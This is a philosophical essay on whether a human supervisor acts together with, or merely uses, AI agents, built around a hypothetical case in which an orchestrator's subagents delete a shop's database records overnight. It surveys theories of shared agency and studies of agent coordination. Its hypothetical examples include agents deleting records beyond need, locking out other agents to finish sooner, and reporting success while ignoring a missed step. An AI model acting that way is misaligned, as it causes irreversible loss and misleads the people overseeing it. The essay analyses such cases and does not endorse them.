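In the first, nobody can predict what the machine will do. A chess engine that plays better than any human is unpredictable in this way, but it is harmless because none of its moves can hurt anyone. But someone who sends out an armed robot without being able to predict whether or how it will complete its mission is reckless, and the unpredictability is the reason to blame them.

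In the second, the machine is reliable but no one can completely rule out harm, as with a well-trained attack dog. Whether the dog's user is responsible depends on how likely and how bad the harm was, and on whether the people who supplied the dog had met their own obligations. If the risk was small and everyone took proper care, Köhler says the harm is an accident. It leaves no responsibility gap, because no one should have been responsible for it.

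Dana could not have listed the steps the agents would take, but she knew they could change the shop's records. If she gave them permission to delete anything and kept no copy, her inability to predict what they would do makes her conduct worse. If she had tested the system on a copy and limited what it could delete, and a rare fault still caused a loss, that loss might be an accident.

Köhler says that the norms for AI users should be stricter because they have more control over AI than over animals and can judge its risks better, but this assumption fits Dana less well. It may be true of a car that performs one kind of task. But a handler who has worked with the same dog for two years may know its habits better than Dana knows a system that can take on almost any office task and whose developer may have updated it last week. Unlike a police dog, the orchestrator also writes instructions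 for other agents, so checking its own behavior would not tell her everything she needs to know. The case for stricter norms seems stronger for developers than for her.

### What the passenger case leaves open

The passenger case shows that supervision does not guarantee joint activity, but it does not rule out joint activity with a supervised machine. Köhler allows that people and AI systems might meet Bratman's conditions if a system's internal organisation let it intend that they do something together. He does not say whether anyone could build such a system, but he thinks most systems will lack this intention because people want a service from them that does not require it.

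Two parties can also fail to act together without one being the other's instrument. A taxi passenger can use the taxi to get home while the driver intends only to reach the address and collect the fare. By Köhler's reasoning, they need not be driving home together, yet the driver is not the passenger's instrument, because she chose the job and is responsible for how she drives. Köhler's passenger case would work equally well with the taxi driver in place of the car, so it can't show by itself that the car is a tool. To show that, Köhler also needs his claim that the car cannot choose its own goals or be responsible.

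A supervisor can use agents as instruments even if the agents act together with one another. A huntsman uses his hounds to catch a fox even if the hounds hunt as a pack. Köhler's norms cover what the huntsman owes his neighbours when the pack runs through their gardens, but they don't show that he is the only one hunting. Similarly, Dana could be responsible as a user of the six subagents even if they had moved the records together, as the outside-planner view holds.

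### Agents that ask questions and object

Köhler was writing about cars, military robots and game-playing programs, but some of his argument does not depend on what a machine can do. Searle's theory would exclude a machine from joint activity whether or not it could talk, and on Köhler's reading so would Gilbert's, unless the machine could be morally responsible. Köhler's prediction that designers will have little reason to build systems that do more than provide a service now looks weaker.

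Some companies now design AI agents to behave like members of a team. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) describes one that a large technology company placed in more than 20 teams over five months. It could file a bug report after following a discussion in the team's chat, or arrange a meeting without being asked. Its developers told it to be friendly and sociable so that people would treat it as a teammate. Interviews with 17 users showed that they kept having to work out for themselves what it was and how to relate to it. They also tended to think that it should earn its freedom gradually.

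The word "teammate" is weak evidence of joint activity. Qadri and colleagues cite a review of 53 experiments on human-AI teams. In nearly half of them, the AI system was closer to an assistant, carrying out one person's commands.

Asking questions doesn't show that an agent is a participant either. A navigation system may ask whether to avoid toll roads, but its only task is still to guide the driver to the destination. If the orchestrator asks Dana at midnight which of two tables is current, it may be treating her only as a source of information. Objecting is better evidence, but a guide dog will also refuse an order to step in front of a car, and Köhler could count that refusal as part of what the dog was trained to do.

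Cases where the supervisor fails to do her own part are more telling. Suppose Dana had agreed to close the shop's website at one in the morning, so that no orders would come in during the move, but slept through her alarm. An agent that intended only to copy the existing records could copy them and report success, but one that intended that it and Dana move the shop's records would have reason to wake her or wait, just as Priya has reason to act if nobody is cooking the main course. The benchmark in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) addresses this kind of failure, in which a model finishes its own task but doesn't help a struggling teammate. All 18 models tested showed clear weaknesses as teammates.

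A developer could write a rule telling the orchestrator to wake the user if the website is still open, and following that one rule would not show much. But if an agent kept adjusting its own work and helping with Dana's in situations no one had written rules for, Köhler would find it hard to call this an imitation of a shared intention. He credits AlphaGo Zero with the aim of winning because it has a state that plays the right role. By the same standard, a state that played the role of intending that they move the records together would be that intention. His argument for the instrument view is therefore partly a claim about what current systems do, and better systems could make that claim false.

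### Defences that do not depend on what the agents can do

Other defenders of the tool view reject Köhler's starting point that AI systems are agents. A letter in *Control panels to clarify user intent with Large Language Models* (2026) says that humans have goals and intentions, whereas any computing machine is "just a tool (or a supertool)", and that calling it an agent causes many misconceptions. The letter is right that calling a machine an agent doesn't prove it is one, but the same is true of calling it a tool.

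*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) argues that even if a language model produces words by using a mapping between its internal states and things in the world, it does not follow that the model uses the mapping intentionally. One philosophical argument holds that using such a mapping lets the model's words be about those things. If so, the orchestrator's sentence "I will move the records" could be about the records without expressing an intention to move them. The overview finds no strong evidence that these systems have the kinds of agency people attribute to them, but this does not show that they lack it.

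In *From AI to Octopi and Back*, Figà-Talamanca compares AI systems to the tentacles of an octopus. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its tentacles. A tentacle's own nerves determine where it bends when it fetches an object, and a severed tentacle keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. A tentacle therefore responds to its surroundings, works without constant direction and adjusts its movements, and some philosophers use these features to identify artificial agents. But we can only make sense of what a tentacle does by referring to the whole octopus. Figà-Talamanca thinks we should likewise understand AI systems by referring to the people who use them or to the wider system of people and technology in which they operate.

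The octopus comparison shows that flexible behaviour can belong to a part of an agent, but it less clearly supports the claim that Dana acts alone. An octopus grows its tentacles and they serve its survival, while a company built Dana's agents and may be running them for thousands of other customers. If the whole that explains the agents' behaviour includes that company, Dana is only one part of it. Figà-Talamanca accepts something like this when he calls AI systems "contested", meaning that when someone acts through them, it can be hard to say whose action it is.

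In *Conceptualizing Agency*, Zhang and Varshney object to the idea that people can share an intention with AI. They begin with the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's view that people who act intentionally know what they are doing, and why, without having to observe themselves. In a group, some members may lack part of this knowledge. A sailor hauling a rope in a storm may not know the captain's plan, but she can defer to the captain and explain her own effort as part of what the crew is doing. Zhang and Varshney say that if a playwright replaces an actor with a program that reads the lines aloud, the program does not defer to the playwright or understand that they are putting on a play.

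Their reason is that joint action requires each party to recognise the other as a conscious subject, which an AI system could not do even with a perfect model of human minds. If they are right, nothing the orchestrator did overnight could make the work joint. But this requirement is much stronger than Bratman's, and someone who rejects it can point out that an orchestrator may be able to explain each task in terms of Dana's purpose, as the sailor explains hers in terms of the voyage.

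Their account also counts against the idea of AI as an ordinary tool. They describe a man who has an AI system draw part of a picture. When someone asks why he shaded it that way, he can only say that this is how the system rendered it. Nobody using a pencil would have to give that answer. Dana would be in the same position if the shop's owner asked why she deleted the records. She could explain why she wanted them moved, but she would have to investigate the deletion as if someone else had done it.

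Another argument for the tool view, made by Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), is that collaboration assumes parties of similar status, which current AI systems do not have. If status means authority, Shapiro's captain is a counterexample. If it means similar capacities for intention or responsibility, young children who play with their parents are a problem, as they were for Köhler's argument from Gilbert.

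### Whether an instrument can also be a partner

There seems to be no direct published reply to Köhler, but philosophers still discuss whether people and machines can act together. Miller (2025), in *Robots, institutional roles and joint action*, considers whether robots could hold institutional roles alongside people and, for example, care for the infirm with them. He examines the ethics of such joint actions but allows that they may not exist.

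Schmidt and Loidolt (2023), in *Interacting with Machines*, take a position between the two sides. They say something is an agent if it controls part of a situation by processing information, so a toy car programmed to steer is a very limited agent, while a wind-up toy isn't an agent at all. They say that a person and a machine cooperate when the person sets a goal that both pursue, the machine takes the person's actions into account, and no one has fully anticipated what the machine might do. This is joint action in a basic sense, with the machine as a partner in a weak sense. Dana and her orchestrator would probably meet these conditions.

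Schmidt and Loidolt reserve full social partnership for conscious beings who can be ends in themselves, meaning they matter beyond their usefulness to others. Some researchers have tried to apply the idea of joint commitment to robots, but Schmidt and Loidolt suspect that a machine without experience would only copy the outward signs of commitment. In the weaker kind of partnership, "intention" means little more than tending towards a goal.

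On their account, something can be a partner in this weak sense without being an end in itself. Dana could therefore cooperate with the agents while using them entirely for her own purposes. Köhler treats collaboration and use as competing explanations of her responsibility, but both could describe what she did. To show that she acted alone, a defender of the instrument view has to explain why this basic kind of cooperation should not count as acting together. The best reason is probably that it requires so little of the machine's intentions.

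The instrument view also requires someone who is using the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) describes an AI agent that trades stocks using bank accounts it controls, without anyone confirming the trades, and notes that such a system may have no human operator. Dana's agents did have one, because she gave them their goal and could have stopped them. The workplace agent that arranged meetings unasked is a harder case. Its team had agreed to have it there and could remove it from the chat, but it is difficult to say which of them was using it when it booked the room.

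## The case that a supervisor plans the activity from outside it

Köhler argues that Dana and her agents share no intention and so don't act together. The same reasoning seems to show that the six subagents don't act with one another either, if each intends only to finish its own task. But some philosophers think that people who share no intention can still act together when they follow a plan someone else made. If so, the subagents could have moved the records together while Dana, who set up the work, took no part in moving them.

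### Two painters who don't care about the house

Shapiro developed this idea because he thought Bratman's conditions could not cover large firms or conscript armies, where many people do their jobs without caring whether the whole enterprise succeeds. In his main example, Abel wants his house painted and offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to follow his instructions. Baker scrapes the old paint off the front, and Charlie then paints it while Baker scrapes the back. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it makes no difference to him, since he will get his money anyway.

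If Baker had intended that the two of them paint the house, he would have had reason to pick up the brush himself, tell Abel, or try to talk Charlie out of leaving. Baker does nothing, so Shapiro infers that he only ever intended to do what Abel told him. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, he and Baker seem to have painted the house together intentionally. The example depends on how Abel pays them. If Abel had promised to pay only for a finished house, both men would have had reason to intend that they finish it, however much they disliked him.

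A subagent that copies one table and then stops would resemble Baker. It may have no goal that covers the other agents' work, and it would not react if one of those agents failed.

Shapiro explains the case by pointing out that Abel's arrangements do for the painters what Bratman thinks a shared intention does. Abel has given them tasks that don't interfere with each other, put the tasks in a workable order, and made himself available to settle disputes. Shapiro concludes that a shared intention is only one of the arrangements that can make people's work joint. It is needed when the participants have to plan the work themselves, because without one nobody would have a reason to finish the planning.

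Abel arranged the tasks so that the results of Baker's scraping and Charlie's painting would fit together. This is the reply to a sceptic who might say that the results merely fitted together. Two strangers who worked on the house on different days, each for his own reasons, could have produced the same result only by luck.

### What the designer and the followers have to do

People can follow the same rule without sharing a plan. Men who take off their hats in church are not usually showing respect together, whereas dancers in a chorus line who take off their hats on the same beat are doing it together. For Shapiro, the difference is that someone designed the routine for the dancers. Where J is an activity, his final analysis is that a large group shares a plan to J if and only if:

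1. Someone designed the plan for members of the group, so that they could J by following it.
2. Most of the participants accept the plan.

To act together, they must also follow their parts intentionally and resolve conflicts peacefully and openly. All of this must be common knowledge, and J must happen because of the plan and their following it.

The designer can be one person or several, and may be among the followers. For example, Baker could pick up the scraper without any instructions, and Charlie could respond by offering to paint. The designer also does not have to intend that the group carry out the plan. Shapiro imagines asking his children to pick up their toys, making clear that it is only a request. He hopes they will do it but does not think his request settles the matter. Each child picks up toys to please him, and each would look better if the other did not. Shapiro says they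 tidied the room together even though nobody, including him, intended that they would.

Followers who accept a plan must do their own parts and be willing to let the others do theirs. They need not know what the others' parts are, as long as they could find out. A subagent that kept locking the other agents out of a table to finish sooner would not have accepted the plan in this sense. Shapiro would exclude it from the group that acted together, even if it completed every task the orchestrator gave it.

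Followers who don't care about the result also make more work for the planner. Shapiro notes that they usually need detailed guidance, and may need someone to monitor them and settle their conflicts. Unlike Priya or Tom, Baker would not step in if a task went undone, so Abel has to plan for that.

### A choreographer who makes every decision

Salomone-Sehr (2023), in *How to be minimalist about shared agency*, asks even less of the followers. He describes a ballet company whose choreographer makes every decision. Each dancer intends only to perform his or her own steps, and one is so vain that he would happily dance alone if the others didn't turn up. Only the choreographer intends that they perform the ballet together, so there is no reason to attribute that intention to the company as a whole. Yet the dancers are plainly performing together.

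On Salomone-Sehr's analysis, people act together if and only if their activities conform to a common plan and that plan helps explain their joint conformity. The second condition rules out coincidence. Suppose two people who have never spoken each decide that they will both jump at a certain moment, and both do. Each person's plan explains their own jump, but nothing explains why the two jumps coincided.

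He represents a plan as three things:

P = ⟨A, G, h⟩

Here A is a set of actions, G is a set of purposes, and h is a function that represents how the actions depend on one another. For Dana's job, A might include copying each table, comparing each copy with the original, and switching the shop over to the new database. G would include having the records in the new database by morning. Under h, each comparison would wait for the copy, and the switch would wait for the last comparison. If the agents switched the shop over before comparing the tables, they would perform the same actions but depart from the plan.

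A plan can coordinate people even if it is bad, or so vague that it specifies only a goal and none of the steps. Salomone-Sehr thinks the mishaps of bureaucracies show how often people act together by doing their parts in an ill-conceived plan. The loss of the shop's records is therefore no evidence that the subagents weren't acting together. The deletion was part of what they did together if one subagent's part in the plan was to clear out old records without checking whether the shop needed them, but not if that subagent deleted them on its own initiative.

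In the section on central planners, he describes how one person's plan can coordinate other people's actions. The planner works out the plan, divides it into roles and assigns them. The followers might intend to carry out the whole plan, or just their own roles, as workers on an assembly line often do. They might not realise that they have roles. For example, some subway stations have footprint stickers on the floor that keep passengers from colliding, and passengers who follow them carry out the station's plan without thinking about it.

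The plan also has to produce the result in the right way. Suppose a mother decides that her son and daughter will each clean their own room, and mentions this to their father. He isn't interested in sharing out the chores, but her remark gives him the idea of punishing the boy by making him clean his room. The girl copies whatever her brother does, so she cleans hers too. The mother's plan caused both children to clean their rooms, but Salomone-Sehr denies that they were carrying it out. He requires a plan to include how it will bring about its own fulfilment, and to work in that way. He criticises Shapiro for having no such requirement.

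The outside-planner view describes Dana best when her agents follow a plan that she largely wrote herself. If she had written out every step, but the orchestrator had ignored her list and run a standard routine from its developer that happened to contain the same steps, the agents would have carried out the developer's plan. More often, a supervisor writes one line and leaves the orchestrator to choose, order and assign the tasks. The orchestrator then resembles the choreographer, and the supervisor is more like a theatre manager who commissioned a ballet.

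### Whether the planner belongs to the group

Neither philosopher says outright whether the planner acts together with the followers. Shapiro says that Baker and Charlie painted the house together and does not include Abel. He opens his essay with a passage from Marx, who says that wage labourers experience the capitalist's plan as the will of "a being outside them". But Shapiro also calls Abel an authority for the painters, and he introduces J-authority as a relation between participants. If Abel has that kind of authority, he must be a participant too.

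Shapiro first defines J-authority by what the leader and follower intend. But a boss is still the boss when an employee has no intention of listening, so in discussing institutions he allows a shared plan to give authority to whoever holds a position. The friends sailing to Nova Scotia could agree that the most experienced of them will be captain, and that person would then have authority whatever she intended. Dana's authority may be of this kind. If the system takes orders from whoever is logged in to the shop's account, a colleague who took over at midnight would have the same power, without any history with the agents. This would explain why the agents follow Dana's orders, but it would not settle whether she is acting with them.

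Salomone-Sehr explains how a central planner coordinates other people but does not discuss whether the planner acts with them. He comes closer to an answer in an earlier article, *Cooperation*, which describes an old-fashioned firm whose director makes all the decisions alone. He says that everyone with a role in the firm cooperates, perhaps including the director.

A more helpful example in the article involves Dominique, who wants to practise teaching. She sees her friend Claude on a climbing wall and starts telling him which hold to grab next. He would rather she left him alone, but he follows her instructions to avoid upsetting her. Salomone-Sehr says that both of them carry out a plan in which she guides and he climbs, even though Claude does not intend to take part in a lesson. Dominique does her part in the plan by giving instructions, without ever touching the wall.

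### A test based on the plan's actions

The climbing example suggests a test for Dana's case. A supervisor is inside the activity if her own acts are among those the plan arranges. In Salomone-Sehr's notation, A must include something she does. Neither Shapiro nor Salomone-Sehr proposes this test, but it applies their theories to a question they leave open. Dominique meets the condition, so she is inside the climbing lesson. A choreographer is inside the performance if she cues the dancers from the wings, but not if she stays at home that night.

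Suppose Dana writes out the steps, gives them to the orchestrator and goes to sleep. Every action in the plan belongs to an agent, so she is outside the activity. Now suppose the plan requires the agents to stop after checking all the tables and wait for Dana to approve the final switch to the new database. She gets up at three, reads the results and approves it. Her approval is one of the plan's actions and the switch depends on it, so she is inside the activity even though she has spent only a few minutes on it.

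Under this test, Dana is inside the activity if the plan gives her something to do and she does it, even if she wrote none of the plan. If the orchestrator had drawn it up and asked her to close the shop's website at one in the morning, she would be inside as soon as she closed it. She would not have to follow the work all night, as she might on the participant view.

Giving the instruction is a harder case. Salomone-Sehr requires a plan to include how it will bring about its own fulfilment, and Dana's plan would presumably do this through her message to the orchestrator. If sending that message counts as one of the plan's actions, everyone who communicates her own plan is inside the activity, and the test excludes hardly anyone. A defender could answer that communicating a plan is not a step in it, just as posting a recipe to a friend is not a step in the recipe. If a colleague had sent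 the message instead, the agents would have had the same work to do. Dominique's instructions are different because Claude's next move depends on each of them. This answer seems right for a single message in the evening, but it is less clear whether it holds for a supervisor who sends her plan in instalments through the night.

Some plans give the supervisor something to do only if a problem arises. If Dana had told the agents to ask her before deleting anything, and nothing needed deleting, she would have slept until morning. Salomone-Sehr's analysis concerns people's activities, so someone who does nothing has probably not acted with the others. But if the plan required her to stay reachable, keeping her phone on and beside her might count as taking part. Being able to cancel the job would not by itself make her a participant, because having a power is not an action.

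Whether Dana took part also depends on which activity we mean and whose plan we consider. The orchestrator's list of tasks may include nothing for her to do, while in her own plan she writes the instruction, lets the agents work, reads the report and tells the shop's owner. She could therefore be outside the activity of moving the records and still take part in the larger activity of getting the shop onto its new database.

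The test can also be too easy to pass. Dana could approve the switch without reading anything and still be inside the activity. A company could make all its customers participants by adding an approval button. The test identifies who has a part in the plan, but someone can have a part without understanding the work or influencing it much.

### Whether authorship is enough to make someone a participant

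Excluding the planner from the joint activity may seem perverse. Abel is the only one of the three men who wants the house painted. The choreographer is the only person who intends the performance as a whole, while the vain dancer would be glad if it failed. A theory that explains joint activity by a common plan counts the dancer as a participant but may exclude the choreographer, who made the plan.

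However, someone can be essential to an activity without taking part in it. A choreographer who created every step of a ballet isn't taking part when a company performs it a century after her death. Salomone-Sehr also argues that a plan can coordinate people when nobody designed it. Passengers leaving a packed subway car may go too fast and bump into the person in front, then slow down and get pushed from behind, until they all settle on one speed. After that, anyone who changes speed risks a collision. Salomone-Sehr counts this speed as a simple common plan, which explains why the passengers keep to it. The example suggests that people can follow a plan together without a planner, though it doesn't prove that a planner is outside the activity when there is one.

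Abel may also seem to belong with the painters because he is there throughout and they take their disputes to him. Shapiro holds that acting together requires settling conflicts, so if the plan is for Abel to settle them, his rulings are among the plan's actions. By the test, he would then be inside the activity when he makes a ruling, because of this continuing role and not because he designed the plan. If he had left written instructions and flown to Spain, he would be outside it, even though he would still have designed the plan. Similarly, Dana could be inside if the plan had her settle conflicts between subagents at midnight and she did so.

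The subway example also makes the theory look too permissive. If the passengers are acting together, then perhaps so is the stranger on Fifth Avenue who keeps pace with Bratman's two friends, even though Bratman introduced the stranger as someone who is not acting with them. Salomone-Sehr accepts that some theorists may want to reserve the term "shared agency" for people with shared intentions, but regards this as a dispute about words. In Dana's case the dispute is about more than words, because if strangers in a subway car act together, then saying that the subagents did so tells us little about them.

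*Salomone-Sehr's Minimalist Account of Joint Action*, from the course notes for Philosophical Issues in Behavioural Science, makes a related objection. It describes a company that plans to hire people who fit its culture. A screener uses software that scores applicants on criteria such as their university and hobbies, and a manager then has to interview the high scorers using the same criteria. Neither intends to discriminate, but together they produce a workforce of very similar people. According to the notes, the two employees meet Salomone-Sehr's conditions but lack the common practical orientation he says every shared activity has.

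He could reply that the hiring plan is their common orientation, since the screener and the manager both select for cultural fit. They don't share the aim of making the workforce uniform, because uniformity is a side effect of following the plan. This reply seems good enough to save the analysis, but it also shows how little "acting together" requires here. The screener and the manager could be as indifferent to each other's work as Baker is to Charlie's.

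Some philosophers reject shared intentions without replacing them with a plan. A talk at the 2026 conference of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology (ESPP) proposed explaining joint action through each person's own actions and dispositions and the environment they act in. On this account, cooperation comes in degrees, so there might be no exact point at which Dana moves from outside the activity to inside it. A supervisor who answers questions all night would cooperate more than one who approves a single step.

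### How much agency the followers need

Even Salomone-Sehr's undemanding theory requires the people whom a plan coordinates to exercise their own agency. If I tie you up, push you into the trunk of my car and drive to New York, we have not gone there together, because your agency played no part in the journey. The British prisoners who built the bridge over the River Kwai worked under threat, and Salomone-Sehr would not call what they did cooperative. But he says that they and the Japanese troops acted together, because the prisoners used their own abilities to carry out the plan.

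Salomone-Sehr requires each follower's behaviour to be intentional under some description. The vain dancer intends to perform his steps, and the subway passenger intends to put his feet on the stickers. The theory excludes honeybees because he doubts that they have intentions of the relevant kind. He suggests that a similar analysis could cover their collective behaviour if the plan specified behaviours instead of actions.

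The followers need not know that they are acting with anyone. Salomone-Sehr imagines a dancer who performs well only when she thinks she is alone, so the choreographer hides the rest of the company from her. She believes she is dancing a solo, but she is part of a group. He admits such a case is at the margins of shared agency. A subagent that receives a single task, with no information about the other five, would be in a similar position.

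This theory requires much less of AI agents than the participant view does. Köhler allowed that a self-driving car might at least intend to drive to its passenger's address. If each of the six subagents has a limited intention like that, they could satisfy Salomone-Sehr's analysis without any of them intending that they move the records together. So someone who accepts Köhler's view of machines could still think that the subagents acted together under a plan.

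Shapiro's version is harder for the subagents to satisfy. They would have to accept the plan, be willing to let the others do their parts, and have common knowledge of this. A subagent that knew nothing about the other five could not have that common knowledge. Asarnow, in *Shared Agency without Shared Intention*, points out that leading theories assume agents whose intentions commit them to plans, and that small children and some animals do not have such intentions. He thinks these theories tell us little about whether those children and animals can share agency, though some of them clearly have sophisticated social lives.

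If the subagents have no intentions of any kind, they are even weaker candidates for participants in a joint activity than the prisoners or the vain dancer. Their work might still follow Dana's plan exactly, as the parts of a watch follow its maker's, but she would then have planned how her tools would run, which is the instrument view.

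## What AI subagents can contribute to a joint activity

Joint action requires each party to be able to do its part, so the dispute about Dana depends partly on what her agents can do. The participant view requires more of them than the outside-planner view does, but both sets of requirements come from theories about adult humans. Some philosophers think these requirements are too high even for many of the things people do together.

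### Between a tool and a partner

Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023) suggest in *Quasi-Sociality* that some dealings with current or future AI may be neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction. They call such dealings quasi-social, and ask whether future language models could be "junior participants" in asymmetric joint actions, where one party has fewer of the relevant abilities than the other. Shapiro's captain has more authority than her crew, but all of them can plan, make promises and understand one another. Dana and her orchestrator may differ in both authority and abilities.

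Like Story, the philosopher Elisabeth Pacherie takes young children as evidence that joint action can require less than Bratman's account seems to demand (quoted in *Pacherie's Objection to Bratman on Shared Intention*). The usual example is an adult doing something with a small child. Strasser adds in *From tools to social agents* that the same social ability can have more than one basis. A machine might therefore have some of the relevant abilities without having them in the way a person does.

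Strasser (2024), in *What are we doing when we interact with LLMs?*, sets out conditions that an artificial partner might meet:

1. It has minimal agency, which means that it acts on representations of its situation. It need not be alive or conscious.
2. It can anticipate what its partner will do next, well enough to fit its own contribution in.
3. It shares a model of the world with its partner, or exchanges social information with it.
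4. At least one of the two has a minimal sense of commitment, such as an expectation that the other will do its part.

In the most minimal case, only the human has the sense of commitment.

The condition of minimal agency departs from the philosopher Donald Davidson's view that no one can have a single intention in isolation. Strasser and Wilby, in *The AI-Stance*, illustrate his view with the intention to pour a cup of coffee, which makes no sense unless the agent also believes that coffee is a liquid and that liquids pour. They object that, on this view, a child would have to jump from having no intentions to having a whole system of connected beliefs and desires, whereas the change seems to be gradual.

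Other theories of agency differ on whether an AI system could meet even this condition. According to Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, the philosopher Christian List counts anything as an intentional agent if it represents how things are and how it would like them to be, and acts on both. The orchestrator plausibly fits that description, since it tracks which tables it has moved and works towards moving the rest. Fourie contrasts this with enactivism, which ties agency to the way living things maintain themselves. Enactivists don't count language models as agents, because they require an agent to set its own boundaries and to have norms that come from the conditions of its own survival.

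### Whether the lower conditions just describe better tools

One objection to Strasser's conditions is that sophisticated tools could meet them too. If only the human needs a sense of commitment, a sailor who feels she can't let her old boat down satisfies that condition by herself. The other conditions would then have to separate partners from tools, and some ordinary devices nearly meet them. A car's lane-keeping system represents the road, predicts from the indicator that the driver is about to change lanes, and sends her warnings, but few people would say that she and the system are driving together.

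Strasser recognises that we could widen the concept of a tool to include tools with social features, but she thinks this would hide real similarities between machines and social partners. She also rejects a separate category for machines, because it would leave two new borders to explain. She prefers a scale that runs from mere tool use, through interactions with machines, animals and infants, to interactions between adults. In *Towards a Blueprint for a Social Animal*, Butterfill and Pacherie (2020) describe a method that could make such a scale more precise. They imagine designing a series of creatures, each of which could survive on its own and has all the abilities of the one before plus something new.

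We can place the lane-keeping system near the bottom of a scale and the orchestrator somewhat higher, but that doesn't determine how high something must be before Dana can truthfully say that she moved the records with it.

Strasser and Wilby offer another reason to think the orchestrator is more than a tool. We predict what an ordinary device will do from its design, but we can predict some AI systems better by asking what a rational agent with their goals would do, at least within the domain they were built for. This distinguishes the orchestrator from a hammer, but it doesn't show that the orchestrator is our partner, because we predict a chess program's moves the same way when we play against it.

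In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò accept that AI systems can act with purpose, but deny that they are even quasi-social. They think the comparison with children fails because young children and animals, though they lack the cognitive abilities of adults, have emotions that help them connect with others, unlike artificial systems. Franda and Sansò therefore explore the idea that AI systems are agents without being social agents.

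Their objection seems strongest for a game between a father and his daughter, where much of the point is being with each other. It is less clear why moving a database should require emotion. Two engineers who feel nothing for one another can do the job together, though Franda and Sansò could reply that the engineers are still capable of such feelings. Even if they are right, their objection hardly weakens the outside-planner view, because a purposeful agent with no social abilities could still carry out its part of a plan that someone else designed.

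### Agency as a property of the whole network

Kropp and Renner (2026) argue in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility* that agency arises from relations within a network of people, machines and organisations, and that no member has it in isolation. They therefore reject the approach taken so far, of asking which abilities each party has. Timaite and Castelle, who study the history of AI research, also dispute the assumption that agency belongs purely to individuals.

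Kropp and Renner develop their view through Noah, a composite case based on two research projects in child psychiatry. Noah learned to wash his hands carefully at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, and the habit became a compulsion. Years later, his therapists offer him a wristband that measures his heart rate variability and skin conductance and gently signals him when his stress rises, so that he can resist the urge to wash. The wristband may adjust its own thresholds as it collects data. Kropp and Renner point out that the human here is often the one behaving automatically, and the device is supposed to help him make conscious decisions again.

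The network also changes what its members are trying to do. Noah's family can learn from the signals which situations upset him. If they then avoid those situations, they would reinforce his anxiety and give the therapists a new problem to treat. Kropp and Renner conclude that some treatment goals emerge only as people use the device.

They call the result "co-agency", which requires only that people and machines shape what happens through their dependence on each other. That is not enough for joint activity in the sense that concerns Dana, which requires linked intentions or at least a common plan. Noah's network includes data protection rules, family expectations and a shortage of therapy places. Dana's would similarly include the old database, the shop's opening hours and the company that built the orchestrator. Someone who holds the instrument view could accept all of this and still say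 that only Dana acted intentionally.

Kropp and Renner adopt the idea that humans have a higher standing in the network, or "head status", partly because people decide whether to bring AI into an organisation and AI systems take no part in that decision. They also say that humans can deliberately change technology, while technology cannot change itself. The claim that technology cannot change itself fits a wristband better than an orchestrator, which can write new instructions for its subagents and new code for them to run.

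Their view is useful here mainly as a warning that if what an agent contributes depends on the arrangements around it, we can't infer its abilities from its behaviour in one setting.

### Four agents and a shared store

An experiment by Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues (November 2026), reported in *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents*, shows how large this effect can be. They gave short arithmetic tasks to four copies of the same language model. Two of the tasks were halves of a single problem. In one run, one agent had to add up the digits of 861298 (34) and another the digits of 659838 (39). Both had to report the product of the two sums, 1,326, but neither had the other's number.

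Each agent could save and read values in a store that its instructions described as attached to its workspace, but all four agents used the same store. No prompt mentioned other agents, so the two partners could answer correctly only if each found the value the other had saved.

The team tested nine models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, most of them 50 times each. They counted a run as coordinated if any agent read a value that another had written. Termites building a nest coordinate in this sense, by responding to traces that others leave behind. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra coordinated in all 50 runs, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 in all 40 of its valid runs. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 2 of 50, and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash in none of 100. A company's higher-tier models did not reliably coordinate more often than its smaller ones.

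Most of the difference came from whether the agents saved their own half of the answer. Gemini 3.7 Flash never saved its half, so its partner had nothing to find. When the researchers put the missing values in the store beforehand, all four models tested, including Gemini 3.7 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5, found and used them almost every time.

The instructions also affected whether the agents coordinated. The researchers had told the agents to keep working through obstacles and to "check your workspace again before submitting". When the researchers removed the part about checking again, GPT-6 Astra went from coordinating in 50 of 50 runs to 1 of 50. Every agent that held half of a problem still looked at the store at the start, when it was empty. But none looked again after their partner had saved something, whereas nearly all had done so when told to check again.

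A second researcher rebuilt the experiment from a written protocol and found the same drop. In an earlier round with new prompts written by this researcher, GPT-6 Astra coordinated in 41 of 50 runs, but both partners answered correctly in only 13. Those runs also used a different setting for how much the model reasons, so the prompts' wording may not explain the whole difference.

The shared store did cause the partners' success. Both GPT-6 Astra partners answered correctly in 49 of 50 runs with a shared store, but in none when each had a private store that looked identical to the shared one. Abrahamsson and colleagues caution that this does not show that the agents intended to coordinate, because agents saved their values about as often in a private store as in a shared one.

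That comparison is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the agents couldn't tell which kind of store they had. An agent that hoped someone would read its notes would have written them in either kind. The agents' recorded reasoning is more informative. Of the 381 agents that held half of a problem and read another agent's value, only 21 mentioned another worker, process or person, and none of the 100 GPT-6 Astra agents did. Most seem to have been looking up a quantity named in their task.

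### Intending the shared goal

Bratman requires each party to intend that they do the activity together, and Searle requires each to have a we-intention. Shapiro's account of large groups and Salomone-Sehr's theory require neither. A joint result is little evidence that the parties have either intention. In the experiment, the partners produced an answer that neither could have worked out alone, but each might have intended only to finish its own assignment.

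An agent waking Dana to close the website would be better evidence. Messages such as "we're nearly done" would be much weaker evidence, because language models learn from text in which people constantly write this way.

Strasser and Wilby think sharing an end is the hardest condition for a machine to meet. They imagine two people making hollandaise sauce, one of them only because Gordon Ramsay is holding him at gunpoint. His work fits with the other cook's, but they are not truly collaborating, because he doesn't share the end. Strasser and Wilby argue that AI systems can be expert at choosing means but cannot compare, evaluate or reconsider ends, which a designer or user sets.

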